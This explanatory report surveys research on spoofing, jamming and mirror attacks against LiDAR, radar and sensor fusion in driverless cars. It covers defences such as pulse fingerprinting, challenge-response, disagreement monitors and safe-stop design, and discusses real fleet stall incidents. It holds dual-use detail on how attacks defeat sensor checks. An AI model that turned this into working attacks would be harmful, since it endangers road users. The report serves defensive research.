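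Hau and colleagues did not claim that their test worked beyond 10 metres. But a wet road may also make closer ghosts harder to detect, because it returns few points from the area where most of the 24-metre shadow in the earlier example lies.

Rain makes continuity checks less reliable because it changes the number of LiDAR points an object returns. A target 13 metres away returned about 100 points in rain of 10 mm an hour and about 50 in rain of 40 mm an hour. A strict check therefore raises false alarms when points drop out, while a lenient one lets false objects through.

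Rain weakens true LiDAR returns more than forged ones because a true pulse crosses the rain twice, while a forged pulse crosses it only once. By the formula that Capraru and colleagues use, rain of 30 mm an hour leaves a true return from 20 metres with about 5% of its strength. A forged pulse sent from the same distance would keep about 21%. Rain also limits where attackers can place their equipment, though the team estimates that they still have a range of at least 6 metres.

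In simulations by Capraru and colleagues, 20 false points could create a ghost car 10 to 15 metres away in both dry weather and rain. At that distance, rain therefore seems to help attackers mainly by weakening the checks. The simulator did not model wet roads, so the team could not use it to test the checks. They expect fog, snow and dust to cause similar problems but did not test this.

### When the attacker knows the check

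Checks on whether outputs agree can fail completely against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to avoid suspicion. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a check that compares a robot model's written plan with its actions. When the attacker only swapped the objects named in the plan, the check ranked an attacked case as more suspicious than a clean one 99.6% of the time. Against an adaptive attack, this fell to 49.3%, which is no better than chance. *FlyTrap*, which attacks drones that follow a target by camera, computes its attack so that different models' outputs stay consistent.

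Xu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks on their camera check. An attacker had to move more than 62% of the tracked points in one image to disrupt the check, and small calculated patches had almost no effect. But both attacks were meant to increase the error and cause a false alarm. An attacker who wants to make the check accept a false obstacle has to keep the error small, and these tests provide little evidence of how hard that is.

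The mirror filter has had a more relevant test, against phantoms brightened to defeat its darkness test. Doubling the phantom's brightness cut the share of its points that the filter removed from 96% to 89% in the real recordings. Without the darkness test, the filter still removed 89% even when the phantom was 100 times brighter. An attacker who changes a phantom's brightness still cannot make a flat mirror transparent. The result covers only fixed, flat mirrors, and Bouferroum and colleagues have yet to test the filter on glass buildings and wet roads, which also reflect laser light.

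The shadow test assumes a limit on how many false points an attacker can inject, and attackers have since exceeded it. Capraru and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that injected up to 4,200 false points per scan, about 20 times as many as Hau and colleagues allowed for. A real car 5 to 10 metres away returns about 2,000 points. Hau and colleagues wrote that no defence would be viable if attackers could match the LiDAR's density. Aiming that many points correctly at a moving car is still difficult, and newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses to make it harder.

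Real objects satisfy all the physical constraints. Bouferroum and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which cardboard boxes beside the road made cautious driving software stop permanently. The sensors measured the boxes correctly, so a check for false data would have found nothing wrong.

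## Can a sensor tell its own signal from a forged one?

Consistency checks examine measurements that the sensor has already accepted. A LiDAR or radar sensor can also defend itself earlier by varying the signal it sends out in a way an outsider cannot predict, so that its receiver can reject any pulse that lacks the variation.

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so if the echo arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 30 metres out and back, and the object is 15 metres away. The sensor then fires in a slightly different direction, and thousands of these measurements make up the point cloud.

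If the road is empty and an attacker's pulse of the same wavelength arrives 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, a basic sensor records a point at 15 metres. Enough well-timed pulses create a false object in the sensor's data. A forged pulse can also hide a real object, because the sensor typically keeps only the strongest return in each direction. The attacker needs precise timing to draw a particular shape, because an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres.

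### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Older LiDARs fire in a fixed rhythm, so an attacker who detects a few pulses can predict the rest. Many newer ones randomly vary the gap between shots. The sensor's own measurements stay accurate because it times each echo from the moment of firing, but an attacker's pulses arrive too early or too late, which scatters the false points. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in five sensors. False points could be misplaced by up to 5 metres in the least random sensor and up to 191 metres in the most random.

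With pulse fingerprinting, a sensor marks its signal by sending two pulses for each measurement and varying the interval between them. If the interval is 300 nanoseconds, an object at 15 metres returns the pulses after 100 and 400 nanoseconds, and the receiver accepts them because they are 300 nanoseconds apart. It rejects a single forged pulse, or a pair with a different interval.

Manufacturers introduced both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another. A little randomness is enough for this because another car's LiDAR is not designed to imitate the signal.

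Even so, the features prevent an attacker from drawing a chosen shape. The team tested seven LiDARs for this, and only the Velodyne VLP-16 allowed it. Nearly all earlier experiments had relied on that 2016 model. The team injected more than 6,000 points into its data, about three times as many as a car close ahead would return. On the Hesai XT32, which has fingerprinting, at most 113 false points got through. Precise ghost cars are therefore mainly a problem for older sensors. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which injects points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, also depends on a known scan pattern.

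Scattered points can still look like a car to some detectors. In simulations based on the measurements, five detectors trained on KITTI reported a false car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16% to 34% on average with it. But even with random timing, one of these designs reported the false car in 90% of cases when trained on a Lyft dataset and in every case when trained on the nuScenes dataset. Those two versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps them find half-hidden cars but also makes them easy to fool.

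### Flooding the receiver

An attacker can hide an object without predicting when the LiDAR will fire, by sending pulses more often than the LiDAR does, so that at least one falls within each measurement. The sensor records that pulse instead of the weaker true echo, and random points replace real objects in its output. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues named this form of jamming the high-frequency removal (HFR) attack.

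Random timing offers limited protection, because the flood is present whenever the sensor fires. The team simulated a vehicle driving at 40 km/h towards a car, using attack effects measured on real sensors. With a LiDAR that uses random timing, the vehicle hit the car in all ten runs whenever the attack began 17 to 20 metres away. With the XT32's fingerprinting, it never hit the car in 70 runs. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* rates random timing as highly effective against removal attacks, which is hard to reconcile with these collisions.

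Fingerprinting has a different weakness. A receiver cannot measure an interval perfectly, so it must accept any interval within some tolerance. If the tolerance is a tenth of the gap between attack pulses, the attack will match the fingerprint by chance in about one in ten measurements. If the attacker shortens the gap to the tolerance or less, the attack will match every time.

Heat normally prevents this, because a laser that fires so fast overheats and its pulses become too weak. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents an adaptive version, A-HFR, that fires its fastest bursts only while the LiDAR scans the object the attacker wants to hide, so the laser can cool the rest of the time. The attacker needs to know the scan's approximate timing.

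### Tests at road speed

No earlier experiment on a moving vehicle had gone beyond 5 km/h or worked from more than 15 metres away. The 2025 team built a roadside system that finds a LiDAR on a car's roof, tracks it and aims lasers at it from up to 110 metres. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h along a straight, flat private road, towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds. It also ran stationary tests, and low-speed tests in which software drove the vehicle.

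| LiDAR | Protection | Attack | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | HFR | Car at up to 60 km/h | Pedestrian hidden at least 96% of the time, down to 20 metres |
| Hesai AT128 | Fingerprinting | A-HFR | Stationary, indoors | All points removed within an area 20° wide and 16° high |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | A-HFR | Stationary, indoors | 96% of points removed within the same area |
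| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | A-HFR | Stationary, outdoors | Car 12 metres away hidden 98% of the time for 15 seconds |
| Hesai AT128 | Fingerprinting | A-HFR | Car at 60 km/h | Pedestrian hidden 100% of the time beyond 40 metres, but 50% at 20–30 metres |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Neither | Timed false points | Car at 60 km/h | About 1,000 points of a ghost wall at 20–30 metres |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Neither | HFR | Software driving at up to 5 km/h | Crash into an inflatable mock car |
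| Velodyne VLP-32c | Neither | Timed false points | Software driving at up to 15 km/h | Vehicle stopped for a ghost wall until the attack ended |

The Livox result is the most worrying for cars at normal speeds. Without an attack, the detector always found the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers during the reaction time, so it cannot stop in time if it first detects a pedestrian 20 metres away.

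The evidence against fingerprinting is weaker when the car is moving. At 20 to 30 metres from the AT128, the attack hid the pedestrian half the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack, so the attack may have had no effect at that range. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues mainly blame their own equipment, which fires only when it detects the LiDAR's light and sometimes missed it. A better receiver might make the attack work as well on a moving car as on a stationary one.

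The crash involved an older LiDAR with neither protection. The vehicle ran on Autoware.ai, an open-source driving program, and without the attack it stopped seven metres short of the mock car. A person drove in the higher-speed tests, so those tests show that the attack can hide a pedestrian from a fast car's LiDAR, but not how complete driving software would respond.

The parts cost about $2,300, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also used more than $10,000 worth of laboratory equipment. The LiDARs in Waymo's taxis are not on sale and may have protections that the team could not test. Before publication, the team informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight driving companies, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate.

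They recommend that companies use newer LiDARs and that manufacturers make timing and fingerprints as random as possible. Software should also check whether the LiDAR is still delivering usable data. A flooding attack leaves a distinctive random scatter of points, and a car that recognises it could at least slow down.

### Why fingerprints stay simple

Sending more pulses makes a fingerprint harder to match but shortens the sensor's range. Eye-safety limits cap the laser's power over time, so a sensor that sends N pulses per measurement must divide the power among them. By the rule of thumb in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, this cuts the range to 1/√N of the original. A LiDAR that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. A wavelength of 1,550 nanometres would allow more power, because the eye tolerates it better than the 905 nanometres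 that most of the tested sensors use.

A narrower tolerance needs no extra power, but it would make the receiver reject more true echoes whose intervals it had measured slightly wrong.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, keep two pulses but also vary their relative strength. For each measurement, the sensor picks a random interval Δt and a random strength ratio r. It accepts a pair of echoes with interval Δt′ and ratio r′ only if

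|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are the tolerances. Distance weakens both pulses by the same factor, so a pair sent at a ratio of 5 to 3 also returns at 5 to 3. A flood of equally strong pulses may match the interval, but its ratio is 1 to 1. An attacker could vary the strengths, but would have to guess the right ratio for each measurement.

The team built a prototype chip and used an HFR attack to hide a pedestrian 40 metres away. With the second check, 73% of measurements were correct; without it, none were. However, the team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than live on the chip. The test took place indoors and did not include A-HFR, the attack that defeats interval fingerprints. The design may also lose some range, because the receiver has to detect the weaker pulse of each pair.

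### Finding the true echo under a flood

Rejecting false pulses does not recover the echo they covered, so members of the same group have worked on detecting floods and repairing the data. According to Nonaka and colleagues, the detector in *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attack's frequency pattern in the raw timing data. It can raise an alarm but cannot restore the missing points. *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the Doppler shift, the change in the light's frequency caused by relative motion.

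*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) recovers the points that a jamming attack hides. During each measurement, a LiDAR records how the strength of the returning light changes over time, then keeps only the highest peak. During a jamming attack, that peak usually comes from the attacker, but the true echo is often still in the full recording.

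Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once, each with its own receiver. The attacker's beam is wide enough to hit all the receivers, so they record the same false pulses at the same moments. True echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. The 2023 measurements had shown a related effect on a LiDAR that fires two lasers at a time. Its false points always came in pairs at the same distance.

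Subtracting the receivers' average signal from each recording recovered fewer than half of the points in simulated attacks, because it left some false pulses and weakened the true echoes. The team therefore trained a neural network to label each moment of a recording as background, true echo or attack. The software deletes the attack pulses and takes the highest remaining peak. With at least four lasers firing together, this recovered 83% to 90% of points to within half a metre.

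The network was trained only on simulated attacks, but it also worked on a real sensor with 96 lasers firing together. It restored 92% of the hidden vehicles when the sensor was stationary and 73% when the sensor was moving at up to 30 km/h. It processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for driving but requires a lot of computing power. The method also needs access to the full recordings, so the manufacturer has to plan for it. It would presumably fail against an attack strong enough to overload the receivers, because no trace of the true echo would remain.

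### Falling silent to catch a forger

A sensor can also expose an attacker by briefly halting its transmissions at random moments while keeping its receiver on. Its own echoes die away almost at once, so a signal that continues must come from elsewhere. To avoid detection, the attacker has to notice the silence and stop transmitting, which takes time even with fast electronics. Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed this method in 2015 as PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication) and tested it on magnetic wheel-speed sensors and radio identification tags, but not on LiDAR.

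In a LiDAR, the check would sacrifice few measurements. If the sensor skipped 1% of its shots at random, an attacker who injected 200 false points per scan would place at least one in a skipped shot in 87% of scans (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Light from another car's LiDAR could also arrive during a skipped shot, so the system would need to detect several such signals before raising an alarm.

An attacker who fires only in response to the LiDAR's pulses would not fire during a silent shot. However, this kind of relay attack cannot place an object closer than the attacker's own device or in a different direction, because the device has to receive each pulse before it can respond. Silent shots would therefore work best with random timing, which prevents the attacker from firing in advance.

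PyCRA is less reliable in sensors that sample slowly. In 2016 Hocheol Shin and colleagues bypassed it on a medical drop counter, which monitors an infusion with infrared light. Their device sampled the signal faster than the counter did, so it could detect when the counter's light switched off and stop its own signal in time. A designer who uses PyCRA therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the attacker's electronics can react.

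### Randomised radar waveforms

Most car radars send a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily and then starts again. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already sending a higher frequency, and the difference gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × frequency difference ÷ (2 × rate of rise).

If the frequency rises by 20 megahertz every microsecond, an echo delayed by 100 nanoseconds differs by 2 megahertz, which corresponds to 15 metres.

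To forge an echo, an attacker has to match when the sweep starts and how fast its frequency rises, and a radar can change both at random from one sweep to the next. If the forged signal rises at the wrong rate, the frequency difference drifts during the sweep, and the signal's energy spreads out instead of forming the sharp peak of a real object. Some LiDARs use the same principle with light. Nonaka and colleagues say these have some inherent resistance to forged pulses but are too expensive for many cars.

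A radar that randomizes its signal to expose forgeries has to change the pattern faster than an attacker can learn it. *MadRadar* (2024) demonstrated an attack that infers an unfamiliar radar's settings from its transmissions, then adds, hides or moves objects in the radar's output. *mmSpoof* (2023) uses a device that reflects the radar's own wave with a small shift in frequency instead of imitating the signal, so the false echo carries whatever random pattern the radar used.

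Varying how fast the radar's frequency rises from sweep to sweep could still expose such a reflector. A shift of 2 megahertz moves the false object by 15 metres at 20 megahertz per microsecond but by only 12 metres at 25, so the object would jump between sweeps unless the attacker measured each new rate and adjusted the shift in time.

### Shielding the electronics

Fingerprints mark the light, but an attacker can also interfere with the circuits behind the lens. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) investigated attacks that use electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. The interference can enter the receiving circuit, the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's condition and the parts that steer its beam, even if the LiDAR has passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests. These tests mainly cover stray interference from other equipment, whereas an attacker can search for the frequency that a particular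 sensor is most sensitive to.

A fingerprint check might reject false pulses that the interference creates in the receiving circuit. It would not help if the beam pointed in a different direction from the one the sensor recorded, or if a false reading from a monitoring sensor made the LiDAR shut down.

The usual remedies are a metal housing, filters on the cables and circuits that are less sensitive to interference. A LiDAR is harder to shield than most electronics because the window it needs for its light can also let in radio waves. A fine metal mesh or a transparent conductive coating can block much of the interference, but it also absorbs some of the laser light, which shortens the sensor's range.

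Shielding mainly forces the attacker to come closer or use more power. A shield rated at 20 decibels cuts field strength to a tenth. Field strength is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so an attack that worked from 10 metres would have to come from about one metre, or use 100 times the power.

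## Do more sensors help, and what should happen when they disagree?

Pulse fingerprints and shielding protect one sensor at a time. A vehicle with several sensors can also compare their measurements, so that an attacker has to deceive more than one of them. Suppose an attack fools each of three sensors in 10% of attempts, independently of the others, and the vehicle follows the majority. The attack then succeeds only if it fools exactly two sensors or all three:

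3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote fails 2.8% of the time, and with five sensors it would fail only 0.9% of the time.

If half of each sensor's 10% failure rate comes from one cause that fools all the sensors together, the vote fails in at least 5% of attempts, however many sensors there are. It fails in 5.8% of attempts with three sensors and 5.1% with five, so the extra two help very little.

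The benefit of adding sensors therefore depends on how independent they are. Engineers can sometimes estimate this for random faults from repair records, but an attacker looks for a cause of failure that the sensors share. The same sticker can fool all three cameras on a vehicle. A camera and a LiDAR measure different things, but they may share a power supply, a clock or a computer.

When two sensors disagree, there is no majority, so the designer has to choose a rule. Suppose an attacker targets both sensors, and each attack succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the other. If the vehicle reacts to any object that either sensor reports, hiding an object requires fooling both sensors, which works 1% of the time (0.1²). Creating a false object requires fooling only one, which works 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). If the vehicle reacts only to objects that both sensors report, the two figures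 swap, so false objects become harder to create but real ones become easier to hide.

### How fusion combines measurements

Sensor fusion software can merge raw measurements, match the objects that each sensor has detected, or track objects separately for each sensor and then combine the tracks. It rarely takes a simple vote. When two sensors measure the same distance, a standard method averages the measurements, weighting each by one divided by the square of its sensor's typical error.

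If a LiDAR is typically off by 0.1 metres and a camera by 2 metres, their weights are 100 and 0.25. Suppose an obstacle is 30 metres away and the camera estimates this correctly, but an attacker makes the LiDAR report 10 metres. The combined estimate is

(100 × 10 + 0.25 × 30) ÷ 100.25 = 10.05 metres.

The camera was right but had almost no effect on the result, because the weights reflect how accurate each sensor is in normal use rather than how easily someone can forge its signal.

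Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, found this kind of imbalance in the driving software Apollo. They tested its camera-LiDAR version in a simulator. When they altered only the LiDAR data on its way to the computer, adding a false object made the car brake hard, and replaying earlier data in reverse order made it hit a stopped vehicle. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety because the software relied mostly on LiDAR for 3D positions.

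Tracking can favour one sensor in a similar way. Many trackers score each object by the logarithm of the odds that it is real. A matching detection raises the score, and a miss lowers it. The more reliably a sensor detects real objects, the more a miss lowers the score. If a camera detects 80% of real objects, a miss changes the score by ln(1 − 0.8) = −1.6. If each false LiDAR detection adds 2.5, the score rises by a net 0.9 per frame. A false object that starts at even odds reaches about 86 to 1 after five frames, without the camera ever detecting it.

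### Two or three LiDARs

Many driverless cars carry several LiDARs with overlapping views. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compared one, two and three LiDARs on the same simulated car. The simulation placed cars and pedestrians around it in 3,115 scenes in a digital model of part of Tokyo. One attack moved some of an object's points to random positions behind it, and the other deleted a whole sector of the point cloud. Both attacks affected only the central LiDAR.

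With two LiDARs instead of one, the strongest versions of these attacks hid vehicles 75% and 65% less often. With three, both attacks hid them about 83% less often. This is because the driving software, Autoware, merges all the point clouds before detecting objects, so points from the untouched sensors fill the gap.

The pedestrian results are too weak to support a conclusion, because with one LiDAR the detector found fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack. The vehicle results depend on the attacker reaching only one sensor. In the two-LiDAR version, the sensors were about 7 centimetres apart, close enough that a wide laser beam might well hit both. The attacker would still need to follow each sensor separately if the attack relied on precise timing, but not if it flooded the sensors with pulses.

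Merging point clouds also does not remove a false object, because the false points from one LiDAR stay in the merged cloud alongside the true points from another. To remove them, the software would have to compare the clouds before merging. Lee and colleagues did not test false objects.

The study is good evidence that an extra LiDAR makes it harder for an attacker with one laser to hide a vehicle, but not that it helps against an attack that changes the scene itself.

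### Deceiving several sensors at once

In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues designed a 3D-printed obstacle whose shape made both camera and LiDAR detectors miss it. This is possible because an object's shape affects both the image a camera records and the points a LiDAR measures. The two sensors can therefore fail from the same cause, even though they use different light and different electronics.

Another method exploits the camera's poor measurement of distance. A box around a car in a picture gives the car's direction but not its exact distance, so the car could be anywhere in a widening wedge of space that starts at the camera. In the "frustum attack", which Hallyburton and other researchers published in 2022, the attacker moves a real car's LiDAR points nearer or farther within that wedge. A car 40 metres away might appear at 30 metres. Its points still line up with the box in the picture,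 so the software detects no conflict between the two sensors. The attack hides the car's true position and can make the car seem to drive straight at the victim.

When Hallyburton and colleagues later tried this on recorded drives, it created a false danger in about 60% of scenes with ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion, compared with about 40% when they placed the false object without regard to the camera's view. In both cases they changed the data directly, as malicious software inside the sensor could. An attacker with a laser would have to make the same changes from outside, which is harder.

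A mirror can cause errors even when the sensors disagree. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed inexpensive mirrors beside the path of a self-driving test car moving at 8 km/h. The car's software identified the reflected points as a vehicle with 74% confidence, and the car stopped. In another test, a mirror hid a traffic cone and the software marked the space as free.

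The detector in these tests used only LiDAR, so the tests do not show that sensor fusion would have failed. Fusion might fail because a mirror phantom appears to the LiDAR but not to the camera, and the same mismatch is common at night, when a camera often misses a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects. Software that always trusted the LiDAR would brake for phantoms, but always trusting the camera would make it ignore real obstacles in the dark.

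A second LiDAR may not help distinguish a phantom object created by a mirror from a real one. A flat mirror's image of an object appears in the same place from every viewpoint, so two LiDARs that both pick up the reflection would detect the phantom in the same place. Yahia and colleagues suggest placing LiDARs farther apart, which could help if a small mirror reflects the object to only one of them.

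They also tried a thermal camera, which detects heat instead of reflected light. It showed nothing unusual at the phantom's location, and the mirror that hid the cone stood out as a cool rectangle against the warm road. A thermal camera costs more and has a lower resolution, and on a hot day objects may be too close in temperature to their surroundings to stand out.

### Monitoring disagreement

Hallyburton and colleagues built two defences against false LiDAR data. The first is a monitor that keeps a track score for each sensor as well as a combined score. In the earlier example, after five frames, the ghost would have a LiDAR score of 12.5 and a camera score of −8. The combined score looks convincing, but the gap of more than 20 shows that only the LiDAR supports the object. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the software treats the track as invalid.

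This does not stop the frustum attack, because the moved car still appears to match the camera image. The second defence therefore estimates each object's distance from that image alone, using clues from the rest of the scene. It tracks the camera's objects and the LiDAR's objects separately and combines only tracks whose positions match. If one track places a car 40 metres away and the other places it 30 metres away, the defence does not combine them.

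The table below covers 36 drives from the KITTI dataset. The middle column gives the share of drives in which a fake LiDAR object created a false danger. The last column gives the number of extra real objects missed per frame when the attacker erased an object from the LiDAR data.

| Design | False danger from a fake object | Extra missed objects per frame after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97% | 0.49 |
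| Ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion | 56% | 0.06 |
| Fusion with a disagreement monitor | 25% | 0.42 |
| Separate camera and LiDAR tracks | 3% | 0.43 |

Both defences greatly reduce the danger from fake objects, but they also remove most of the protection that ordinary fusion gives against hidden real ones. With ordinary fusion, the system still detected most of the objects erased from the LiDAR data because the camera picked them up. The defences discard any object that only one sensor supports, whether an attacker has added a fake car to the LiDAR data or erased a real one from it.

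The paper's safety measure counts only false dangers, not cases in which a vehicle wrongly treats the road as clear. Separate tracking looks close to a complete solution by that measure, but a buyer who also worries about hidden pedestrians should not accept it as one. Even when there was no attack, separate tracking missed somewhat more objects than the other designs.

A disagreement monitor is more useful if it keeps the object and marks it as doubtful. The planning software can then slow the car while the system gathers more evidence. A third sensor, such as radar, could help determine whether the object is real, if the attacker has not deceived that sensor too.

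### Checking position against motion

Sensors can also disagree about where the vehicle is. Many robots and driverless cars track their movement by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier scans, a method called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). If an attacker adds a false wall that moves back and forth to the scans, the software may match the moving wall and calculate that the vehicle has moved.

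Buildings and other distinctive surroundings used to make such attacks difficult. *D-SLAMSpoof* overcame this by fitting the shape and movement of the false wall to the matching method. In simulated drives, it shifted the estimated position by at least 3 metres in 87% of trials, compared with 23% for an earlier attack. It also succeeded in nearly every run on indoor data from a real LiDAR, though the sensor was an old, unprotected model, the Velodyne VLP-16.

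The defence in the same paper, ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR's account of the movement with dead reckoning, which estimates movement from motion sensors and the turning of the wheels. False laser light does not affect either. The software:

1. compares the two estimates of the vehicle's direction of travel and of its speed
2. combines the differences into one score, D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error, where w₁ and w₂ are weights chosen in advance
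3. discards the LiDAR position and switches to dead reckoning if D exceeds a threshold
4. restarts the LiDAR matching when the attack ends and joins the new path to the old one.

On two simulated courses that the team had not used to set the weights, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the position errors that the attack caused. The team tested the attack on real sensors but the defence only in simulation. It also found that good weights are hard to choose without knowing the route beforehand. The published tests do not settle whether an attacker could stay below the threshold by shifting the position very slowly.

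Dead reckoning helps only for a short time because small errors add up. A heading error of half a degree puts the estimated position 0.29 metres off to one side after 33 metres. *D-SLAMSpoof* cites 0.29 metres as enough for a car to leave its lane on an ordinary road. At 50 km/h, the car covers 33 metres in about 2.4 seconds. That may be long enough to get through a brief attack, but a car that has to pull over would probably also need its cameras or another trusted sensor.

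The defence is harder to defeat outright than a comparison of two LiDARs, because an attacker must also deceive the motion sensors or the wheel sensors, which requires different equipment. Sound can disturb some gyroscopes, but synchronising this with a laser attack on a moving vehicle would be much harder than either attack alone.

### What to do after an alarm

When a system's inputs are unreliable, it needs a fallback mode in which it does less but is less likely to cause harm. A vehicle has four main options.

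| Response | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Traffic behind that can slow down too | May come too late for a hidden obstacle close ahead |
| Stop | A place to stop outside the traffic lane | Blocks the road if there is no such place |
| Hand over to a person | An alert driver, or a free remote assistant and a working connection | Many vehicles may need help at once |
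| Continue on trusted sensors | Knowing which sensors are wrong | Less information, and errors that may grow |

The choice between braking and driving on depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a doubtful object is real, B the harm from a needless hard stop and C the harm from hitting a real obstacle. Braking is the better choice roughly when

p × C > B, or p > B ÷ C.

If a collision is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake whenever the chance that the object is real exceeds 1%. This is sensible in ordinary driving, but it means that an attacker can make the vehicle brake with a fake object even if the estimated chance that it is real is only 2%.

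Slowing down gently does much less harm than a hard stop, so weaker evidence can justify it. It also makes the next decision easier, because a car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs only about 5 metres from 30 km/h, and it collects twice as many scans per metre at the lower speed. A sensible design would therefore slow the car at the first sign of disagreement and brake hard only if the evidence persists or the object is very close. A brief attack would then delay the car by a few seconds instead of making it block a lane.

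Making a vehicle stop more readily when its sensor readings are in doubt reduces the risk that it will drive on into real danger, but also makes it easier to immobilise. No setting removes both risks. The problem is worse for a fleet, because every car usually runs the same software and responds to the same trigger in the same way. Interference with satellite navigation or a mobile network could affect every car in a district, whereas a roadside laser can affect only the cars that pass it.

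### When many driverless cars stopped at once

Driverless cars have stopped in large numbers before. Nobody has publicly attributed any of the cases below to an attack, but they are still useful evidence because an attacker would only have to reproduce the trigger.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes, and Waymo then suspended the service.

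The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. A calculation using mostly invented numbers shows how they can fail as the fleet grows. Suppose 40 assistants serve 800 cars and each request takes two minutes, so the assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If each car drives for an hour between requests, the assistants have time to spare. If each drives for only 20 minutes, 800 moving cars would make 2,400 requests an hour. The queue then grows until only 400 cars are moving. The other 400 are stopped, with 40 being helped and 360 waiting for an assistant.

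The real fleet had 800 to 1,000 cars, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). The backlog also affected emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer at least once. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The head of the city's emergency department complained that responders had to move the cars themselves.

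The second case looks more like a central failure. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The cars stopped in place, some in the fast lane, according to Tech Brew (2026). Nobody was reported hurt, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars nationwide.

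Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure", which does not identify the technical cause. While the investigation was still under way, analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) speculated that a communication fault or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop" in all the cars. If they are right, a mechanism meant to make each car safe created a hazard when it stopped 100 cars at once.

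Smaller incidents followed. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). In November, several stalled on the city's flooded streets (*Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, Slashdot, 2026).

### Making a safe stop harder to abuse

Engineers call the state that a driverless car should reach after a failure a "minimal risk condition". The standard example has always been a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere outside the traffic lane, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. In practice, the term has become vague. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that SAE J3016, the engineering standard that uses the term, should set a minimum requirement. In his view, pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not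 pause should not count as reaching a minimal risk condition.

Requiring the car to at least pull over to the kerb would make an attack less rewarding, because a car there blocks far less traffic than one in a junction. The car would need enough equipment still working to get there. A designer could reserve a camera, a radar and a small separate computer for this, and let the car pull over without permission from a remote assistant. If it needed permission, an attacker could strand it in its lane by jamming the mobile network.

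Smith also found that driverless-car companies often handle requests for help poorly when there are too many. In San Francisco, some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them mattered. Assistants who treat each car separately may spend time on one that cannot move until another has gone. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans, drawn up with local officials, that cover lost communications and overwhelmed assistants.

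A fleet operator can also compare reports from many cars to find the source of a problem. If 20 cars report a disagreement between camera and LiDAR at the same junction within an hour, a roadside cause is more likely than 20 separate faults. The operator can route other cars around the junction and send someone to look for a laser or a mirror. This helps against a local attack, but not against one that reaches the operator's own network.

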